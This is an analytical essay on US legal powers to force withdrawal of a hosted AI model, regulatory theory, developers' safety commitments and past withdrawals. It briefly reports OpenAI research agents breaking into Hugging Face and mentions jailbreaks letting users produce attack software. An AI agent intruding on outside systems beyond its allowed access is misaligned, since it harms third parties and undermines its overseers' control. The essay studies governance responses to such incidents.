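Some export rules depend on what a customer intends to do, but most of these concern missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. One that might apply to a cyberattack requires American companies to get a license before supporting the military intelligence agencies of certain countries. "Support" includes any service that a company knows may help those agencies. If officials told a developer that one of these agencies was using its model, the developer would have to cut off the agency's access. The rule would not apply to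 an ordinary criminal gang.

Export orders are hard to challenge, which is a large advantage for the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the law that companies normally use to contest federal decisions. A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds what Congress allowed, but it can't win merely by showing that officials reasoned badly. An export order on a doubtful legal basis may therefore last longer than an equally doubtful order under another statute. The June dispute left open whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

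### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the US Code) gives the president powers over communications in wartime and other emergencies. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but can close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Internet traffic to a data center travels mostly by cable, so the stricter condition would probably apply.

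That condition may be easier to meet than it was a few years ago, because the United States has been fighting in Iran. But a proclamation of war based on that conflict would have little to do with a domestic gang misusing a chatbot. It's also unclear whether a data center is a facility for wire communication. It sends and receives messages by cable, as most offices do, but it mainly does computing. If judges decided that using cables for messages was enough, a president could close nearly any business with an internet connection. The Institute for Law & AI ranks section 706 among the less promising powers, and it seems even less promising for this purpose.

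### The limits on presidential power

If no statute fits, the president might claim that the Constitution itself lets him act in an emergency. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle. In April of that year, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do so, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him.

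At the time of that case, in 1952, the Defense Production Act still included a procedure for taking property, but the government told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Truman lost even though the country was at war and he had a statute he could have tried to use. Congress let that power expire the following year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. A presidential order to withdraw a model would currently fall in the uncertain middle category, because Congress has neither granted nor forbidden such a power. The president's position would be much weaker if Congress passed the July version of the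 FRONTIER Act, which would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Failed bills could also matter. In *Youngstown*, several justices gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 not to include a seizure power in a major labor law. A developer might make the same point about Ted Lieu's kill switch bill if it fails. The bill covers systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The comparison would be fairly weak unless Congress debated the power and voted it down, since most bills fail without anyone deciding much about them.

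Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would make demands under the Defense Production Act harder to defend the further they stray from priority access to existing products. The justices showed some disagreement about the doctrine in the tariff case, where only three of the six in the majority relied on it and the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute.

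The scale of an order would probably affect how strictly judges applied the major questions doctrine. Requiring every developer to get permission before releasing a model plainly raises a major question, but taking one model offline for three days during an attack might not, even if it costs the company a lot of money. Officials relying on an old statute would therefore have good reason to keep the order narrow and give it an early end date.

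An order can also achieve its purpose before a court strikes it down. Truman seized the mills on April 8, a trial judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court affirmed that ruling on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. That was fast for a case this important. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whose analysis Rozenshtein cites, expects a developer facing an order under the Defense Production Act to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. If the emergency lasts only 48 hours, it may be over before the court acts.

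### A model that helps attackers disable hospitals

Suppose that attackers are using an American company's hosted model to break into hospital networks. Patient records are locked, and several emergency rooms are turning ambulances away. Officials ask the developer to withdraw the model. The developer doubts that its model is to blame and refuses. Officials could try any of the following within a day, though their chances in court differ widely:

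| Power | What officials could do within a day | How secure it would be in court |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Demand logs and details of suspicious accounts | Fairly secure |
| Priority order under section 101 | Put the hospitals' defenders first in line for computing power and technical help | Secure for services the company already sells |
| Allocation order under section 101 | Order the machines running the model to do other work | Doubtful, and weaker if nobody needs the machines |
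| IEEPA sanctions | Bar the developer from serving named foreign hackers | Secure if the evidence against them is good |
| IEEPA ban on the whole model | Prohibit all use | Weak |
| Export control letter | Cut off foreign users | Doubtful, but hard to challenge |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close the data center's connections | Very weak |
| The president's own constitutional authority | Order a complete shutdown | Very weak without support from Congress |

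The powers that might take the model offline are less likely to hold up in court than those that would leave it running. Whether this matters depends largely on who the attackers are. If they work for a foreign government and officials can identify their accounts, sanctions would cut them off without harming other customers. If the attackers are foreign but unidentified, an export control letter could work as it did in June, but the shutdown would be much wider.

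If the attackers are Americans, or nobody knows who they are, officials have no secure way to order the model offline. Their best remaining option would be allocation under the Defense Production Act. They would have a respectable argument that protecting hospitals counts as national defense, because health care is officially a critical infrastructure sector, but they would still need to show that the hospitals' defenders could use the machines. If the Act had lapsed when the attack came, allocation would be unavailable too.

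A judge might still leave a legally doubtful order in place at first. Judges deciding whether to suspend an order before a full hearing consider the public interest as well as the law, and few would want to restore the model while ambulances were still being diverted. This reason for leaving the order in place would weaken as the hospitals recovered. A president relying on existing powers could therefore probably keep the model offline for the worst few days, but would have much more trouble keeping it offline for the weeks the developer might need to fix it.

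## The case for cooperation backed by a reserve power

Officials who rely on old emergency statutes are bargaining with a threat that may not hold up in court. Supporters of a mixed system want a legally sounder threat that officials seldom have to carry out. Officials would first ask the developer to withdraw the model. If it refused, they could use a reserve legal power to order the withdrawal.

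Anthropic took a similar position in its June statement, which supported a government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Fable 5 case followed the same sequence of a request and then an order, but without any written rules. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained of a "total lack of rules" on how the government could have such a model turned off.

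### Why a credible sanction may rarely be needed

The main theory behind this approach comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how regulators get companies to comply. It draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies, where he met managers who wanted both to make money and to obey the law. A regulator that only persuades will be exploited by companies that care mostly about money, while one that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of the others and spend its time in court.

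The book therefore recommends tit-for-tat, in which the regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a company that cheats, and cooperates again once the company complies. The political scientist John Scholz had used game theory to argue that this works even with a company that cares only about profit, as long as both sides expect to deal with each other again.

Sanctions should rise in steps, from a warning letter through fines and prosecution to the loss of a license. Ayres and Braithwaite call this an enforcement pyramid, because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion. If a regulator's only sanction is a drastic one, such as taking a television station off the air, companies will doubt that the regulator would use it. Something similar may have happened in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the directive's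 breadth as unprecedented, so Anthropic had little reason to expect it on Friday morning.

The earlier figures help to show when a threat would work. Suppose officials ask Anthropic to disable a model's hacking functions for two weeks, which would cost it $100 million. If it refuses, they may order the whole model offline, at a cost of $645 million. Let *r* be the chance that refusing leads to such an order. Leaving aside any worry about the harm itself, agreeing is cheaper if

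$100 million < *r* × $645 million

or when *r* is above about 16%. But suppose officials ask for the full withdrawal from the start. Agreeing then costs $645 million and refusing costs *r* × $645 million, which can't be more. The company might as well wait for the order. A reserve power therefore produces cooperation only if officials ask for less than they would order, or if the order brings some extra cost.

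In practice an order will often be broader, because officials without help from the developer's engineers can do little except have the whole model switched off.

The same reasoning applies to whole industries. Companies may regulate themselves to avoid a stricter law, and an industry association may press a stubborn member to comply because its refusal could bring tougher rules for everyone. The bills in Congress could put similar pressure on the companies that signed the September 2026 pledge, as long as they think a bill might pass.

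The theory has less evidence behind it than its influence suggests. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. The book calls these agencies "benign big guns" but notes that the data couldn't show how well they achieved their goals. An agency that never punishes anyone may be very persuasive, or it may be too friendly with the industry. *Responsive Regulation*, a page on Braithwaite's website, lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime.

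He has also narrowed the claim. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research finding that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and concludes that the "benign big gun" idea fails as a general theory. Switching off a model is very different from armed struggle, but the article warns against assuming that a harsher final sanction always brings more cooperation.

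### Voluntary agreements under section 708

US law already has a way to organize the cooperative part of such a system. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that help the national defense. The companies get a defense against antitrust claims that they colluded to limit competition. Unlike most of the act, Section 708 does not expire.

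The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets strict conditions on the antitrust defense. A company has to prove that it acted within an approved agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company's purpose was to break the antitrust laws. The attorney general must also find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it. A separate defense covers breach of contract if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement in an emergency.

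These safeguards take time. Officials normally have to consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least 10 days before they consult companies, and must give seven days' public notice of a meeting to draft an agreement. If an event has damaged critical infrastructure, the president can personally waive the 10-day consultation, but the attorney general's written finding is still necessary.

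The COVID-19 pandemic showed how slow it can be to set up a voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) scheduled the first drafting meeting for May 21, 2020 (FEMA, 2020), and announced the finished agreement 88 days later, on August 17 (FEMA, *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act*, 2020). The aim was to share information so that protective equipment and other medical supplies reached people faster. The detailed plan for protective equipment came only in December (Federal Register, *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy for the Manufacture*, 2020). FEMA added four more plans the following May, including one for diagnostic tests (FEMA, 2021).

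An agreement on AI would have to be in place before the emergency. It could commit all developers to check their own models whenever one developer finds a dangerous flaw, and to disable the same function at the same time. That would ease two problems from the Fable 5 dispute, because customers couldn't switch to an equally risky rival and officials would have less room to single out one company. However, competitors who agree to reduce supply would face much more suspicion than the companies in the pandemic agreement, which helped them increase it, even with the attorney general present.

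### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme of this kind in 2023, called coordinated pausing. As Felstead (2026) describes it in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. For a model already on sale, the equivalent would be to withdraw it or the dangerous function.

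The scheme has four versions, which differ in how firmly they bind the developers:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises few antitrust problems because there is no agreement, but rivals can carry on.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause. A court might treat this as a plain limit on output, which is illegal whatever the reason for it.
- Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test still restricts what another can sell.
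- A law requires the tests and the pauses. The antitrust problem then largely disappears, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Developers can't count on safety as a defense in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses can owe triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a federal law protecting joint research excludes agreements to restrict output, and he suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk.

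Section 708 might provide the missing protection sooner, if officials could show that a pause helps the national defense. The government could supervise a voluntary agreement and keep the statutory version in reserve in case a company drops out. Some people in the industry want this kind of help. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

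### One possible protocol, hour by hour

The following timetable is an illustration, and no legislature has adopted it. It assumes a hosted model, a single government office with the power to issue orders, and a report that a jailbreak lets users produce working attack software.

| Time | Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The office sends a written request that describes the hazard and the smallest restriction that would end it | A demonstration that government testers have repeated themselves |
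| Hour 1 | The developer's emergency contact replies, and both sides rerun the test together | The exact prompts and the version of the model |
| Hour 6 | The developer agrees, offers another remedy, or refuses with reasons | Its test results, logs of any misuse, a comparison with rival models, and a list of customers whom a shutdown would endanger |
| Hour 8 | A senior official who took no part in the talks signs a temporary order or drops the matter | Findings that the flaw is real, that serious harm is likely within days, and that the developer's offer would not prevent it |
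| Hour 13 | The developer completes the withdrawal | Confirmation from the developer and its cloud partners, and a check from outside |
| Hour 72 | A judge upholds, narrows or cancels the order | The full record, with classified parts in a closed hearing; the government has to prove its case |
| Hour 181 | The order expires after seven days offline, unless the judge extends it | New tests showing that the hazard remains |

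Five hours is a realistic time for a prepared company to complete the technical work. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

The office would need to repeat the test itself because even many warnings can be based on little evidence. At least five companies besides Amazon contacted officials about Fable 5, but their warnings would count as separate evidence only if each company had found the problem independently. The hour-6 comparison with rival models would have put Anthropic's main argument on the record before any order.

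A written request would also establish when a deadline starts. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts Anthropic's 90 minutes from the written order. That order came more than four hours after the phone call in which, according to the company's side, officials set the deadline.

If attackers were already disabling hospitals, 13 hours would be too long to wait. Officials could then skip the request and issue the order at once, with a hearing the next day. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar exception, but the seven days here would cost Anthropic about $322 million, less than a sixth of what that bill's 45 days would cost.

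### Whether the request would still be voluntary

A developer that knows an order may follow is not free, in the ordinary sense, to refuse. Supporters of a reserve power can reply that officials already apply pressure, and that a statute would at least limit what they could threaten. Events in June lend this reply some support. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of June 2, although the framework in that order was voluntary.

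Officials can also use a power meant for one problem to win concessions on another. Rozenshtein reported that in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the Defense Production Act. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls at the end of June, Lutnick announced that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models, a promise that went well beyond one jailbreak. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concluded that the department had "strong-armed" the company. A statute could require that the conditions for lifting an order address only the hazard that justified it. Officials could still hint at lost contracts or investigations, and only the law on coercion would restrain them.

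A credible threat also makes mistaken requests succeed, which is a harder problem. Suppose Anthropic is certain that the officials requesting the $100 million restriction are wrong and that a judge will cancel any order at hour 72. Refusing would still take the model offline for 59 hours and cost about $113 million, so accepting the restriction would be cheaper. If the judge ruled by hour 48, the loss would fall to about $67 million, and the company could afford to refuse. Compensation for orders that a court cancels would have a similar effect.

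So the charge of coercion is partly right, and how much it matters depends on how quickly a developer can get a decision. The office should also have to publish every request eventually, including those developers accepted. Otherwise the public would not learn how often companies had agreed to restrictions that a judge would have rejected.

### Whether an unused power would work in an emergency

If the theory is right, years could pass without an order. Officials who had handled the last one would leave, phone numbers would go out of date, and no court would have ruled on the hard questions. Developers might start to suspect that the office would never act, and the threat would weaken even though the law had not changed.

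Ayres and Braithwaite suggest publicizing a case in which the regulator followed through, so that the whole industry hears of it. The June directive probably had this effect on OpenAI two weeks later. But the fear from one disputed case fades, and it doesn't keep officials competent. Smaller sanctions, such as a fine for missing the six-hour reply or an order that disables a single function, could do more because officials would use them more often. Product recall agencies stay in practice partly because they deal with faulty goods all the time. An AI office could run a surprise drill with each developer every year, in which a judge takes part and the developer disables a test copy of its model.

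The theory is also weakest in the most serious cases. Inspectors deal repeatedly with the mines and nursing homes they regulate, so both sides have a reason to protect the relationship. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and expects to meet the regulator just once. A frontier developer usually expects to deal with the government many more times, but it may care little about those future dealings if it is close to bankruptcy or believes its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals. Officials would depend on cloud providers to act against such a company, so the drills would have to include those providers too.

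## Have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Officials would need a reserve power less if developers kept their promises without one. The commitments made in 2023 and 2024 are now old enough to check, but most of the evidence concerns promises to test models and publish reports, which burden a developer far less than withdrawing a model would.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all of them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the text word for word. They then looked for documents each company had released by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored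 every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The original seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments more closely matched what the first group was already doing. If so, the first group's higher scores partly reflect things those companies would have done anyway.

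The companies kept some promises far more often than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | 8 |
| Red-team the model internally | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |

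Every company described its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell it, but only five published safety evaluations, which might put buyers off. The last row probably matters most for a withdrawal, because officials who know little about a model can't make a good case for taking it offline. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point in that row by giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models.

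Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give Palantir zero in one and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they don't make models that generate either.

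A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies never agreed to publish proof, apart from promising to report on their models, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The scores may therefore be too low. They may also be too high in places, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with the child-safety group Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

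### Safety frameworks after Seoul

According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish their risk thresholds before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from November of that year, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during 2025. At most five of those 12 frameworks could have existed at the start of the year, so roughly three-quarters of the 20 signatories had none a few weeks before the deadline.

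Publishing a policy document is about the easiest promise in the Seoul text to keep, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found in November that eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework, nine months after the February summit. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

A higher count of published frameworks today would be weaker evidence of goodwill, because California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices meet California and EU requirements. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Keeping separate documents is sensible for a company with several regulators, but California's attorney general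 would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

A company can also publish a framework without following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording is too vague to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterward whether it kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposed outside reviews for this reason, and reported that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had agreed to commission them.

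The most detailed admission of failures comes from Anthropic's review of itself. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and the lapses look small. It also extended the limit to six months. Most of these lapses would have been hard for outsiders to find.

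### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the same promise can be read in very different ways. Google launched the model in late March 2025, calling it its most capable yet, but published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House and at an international summit. A week later Google published a six-page model card, a summary of the model's abilities and risks. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its account of the safety tests "meager". A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

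Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged, and that it would publish a fuller report with the final version of the model. It had labeled the March version experimental. In the White House text, companies promised reports on major public releases but set no date for them, so Google could argue that it had kept the promise, if late. But the public had been using the model for three weeks before the first card appeared, and according to PauseAI, a campaign group, the version Google released alongside that card was essentially the same.

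The evidence on outside testing is worse for Google. The first card didn't mention any. An update on April 28 referred to external testers without naming them. Google did not disclose in later reports whether governments had taken part, though the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain this. It eventually told Time magazine that the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust and asked it, among other things, to define clearly when a model counts as deployed.

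OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model (Fortune, 2025). Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it contained about as little detail as Google's. None of these companies said it was abandoning its commitments. A developer could likewise refuse a withdrawal request without saying it was abandoning its commitments.

### When companies rewrite the rules

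OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under its earlier policy, it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new one, it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with adequate safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

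OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable, and that it wanted clearer rules for judging those safeguards. That is a fair reason for dropping a flat ban on high-risk models. The clause about rivals is harder to defend as a safety measure. A developer can also use it to answer a withdrawal request by pointing to a competitor's model that is just as dangerous and still on sale. Anthropic made much the same argument about GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

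Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped an implicit requirement to pause training from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, calls the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals on which it grades itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

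Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For example, a RAND report had found that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part.

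Anthropic's remaining reason was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its own thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. If a developer with full access to its model can't settle the question in months, officials who have an afternoon to decide whether to ask for a model's withdrawal will often have to guess at the risk.

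Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety promises. Anthropic replied in effect that it had always planned to revise the policy. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Critics had wanted an obligation to pause, and nobody had doubted that Anthropic was free to do so.

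The timing of these revisions is uncomfortable because they came when stricter requirements were taking effect or getting close. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy before its models reached the higher levels, where compliance would have been most demanding. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter safeguards into effect, it had also narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds.

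OpenAI also held back some development when it rewrote its framework. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped many research models from running code until it had secured the machines. Its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release, so the old framework still had some effect.

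However, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team responsible for the framework (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have a longer record of regulating themselves. American chemical companies launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

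King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. They compared members with companies outside the program, allowing for size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After 1990, non-members' yearly emission cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' cuts grew by less than 2. King and Lenox still found a gap in a stricter comparison of each company with its own earlier record. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, by 0.045 units a year on a standardized scale. This effect was small, about a ninth of the normal variation between companies, and was not statistically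 significant in the stricter comparison. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make their performance look worse than it was. The safest conclusion is that the program didn't make its members improve faster.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with nuclear power, where the industry's own institute inspected plants with the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs rely on pressure from governments or campaigners, and often on outside inspectors. The chemical industry eventually reformed Responsible Care, and King says his and Lenox's study played a direct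 role.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises change conduct at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely and if they had made the promise without being explicitly threatened. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

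Their result complicates the case for a reserve power. It supports frequent inspections and drills, but it also suggests that a promise made under threat may be worth less than one made freely. The comparison with AI is loose, since a plant's emissions are easier to measure than a model's risks. AI promises are probably harder to rely on for that reason, because a company can more easily appear to keep them without doing so.

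### What a kept promise predicts

A developer's record of publishing reports and running tests is a weak guide to whether it would honor a costly withdrawal request. OpenAI and Anthropic scored almost the same in the study by Wang and colleagues, but in June 2026 only OpenAI agreed to the government's request. Two cases can't prove much, but the cost of agreeing explains the difference better than the scores do, since only Anthropic's model was already on sale.

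Promises to pause haven't predicted pauses very well either. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, nine months after it had removed its promise to pause. It did so because it judged the danger to be real, as OpenAI had when it showed restraint in August. The compliance studies contain no case in which a developer disputed the danger of a product it was selling.

A bad record is probably more informative than a good one. If the pattern that Short and Toffel found among industrial plants carries over, officials should expect less from a developer that has broken easy promises. A company that failed to publish a framework even nine months after its deadline may not have rehearsed a shutdown or named anyone to handle officials' requests. Officials would then have reason to allow little time for voluntary compliance and to prepare a binding order in the meantime.

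## How quickly AI systems have been withdrawn

The few cases in which companies have restricted or removed a system are better evidence of how fast a developer would take a model offline than its record of publishing reports. In the table, the time to act runs from the request or order unless the entry gives another starting point.

| When | System | Who asked, and with what power | Time to act | What stayed available | Return |
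|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority, by order | About a day | ChatGPT everywhere else | Four weeks later |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek in Italy | Data protection authority, by order | App left the stores a day before the order | Installed apps and downloadable weights | Open-ended order |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek in South Korea | Privacy regulator, by recommendation | 15 days from its first questions | Installed apps and the website | 10 weeks later |
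| April 2025 | Update to GPT-4o | Nobody | About two days after OpenAI recognized the fault | The previous version | Not restored |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Nobody; OpenAI was replacing it | Immediate | GPT-5 | Within days, for paying users |
| October 2025 | Gemma in Google's AI Studio | A US senator, by letter | About a day | Developer access and downloadable weights | No date given |
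| January 2026 | Grok's sexualized images | Several governments, by requests, investigations and national blocks | Nine days from the British regulator's first contact | Image-making in the separate Grok app | National blocks ended within weeks |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos for one telecom company | US government, by request | "Quickly", according to a source close to Anthropic | Access for other customers | Not known |
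| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, by request and then order | About nine hours from the request, under five from the order | Anthropic's other models | Fable 5 after 19 days |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | US government, by request | Before general release | Access for about 20 approved customers | Wider release planned within weeks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's research agents | No known request | 10 days from the start of the attack | OpenAI's products | In stages, after new safeguards |
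| September 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models for British testers | US government, by request | Not known | Not known | Not known |

### Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data immediately. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did nothing to check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it had responded to the order or face a possible fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day and restored access on April 28, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

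Italy's block was fast, but anyone with software that hides a user's location could still reach ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools for getting around blocks. A national block may protect ordinary users from a carelessly made product, but it would hardly slow a determined attacker.

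The same authority got less cooperation from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The authority sent the company questions on January 28, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek then replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block on January 30. People who had already installed the app still had it, and anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's main models.

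South Korea's privacy regulator recommended a suspension. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law, and stopped new downloads on February 15. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on April 28.

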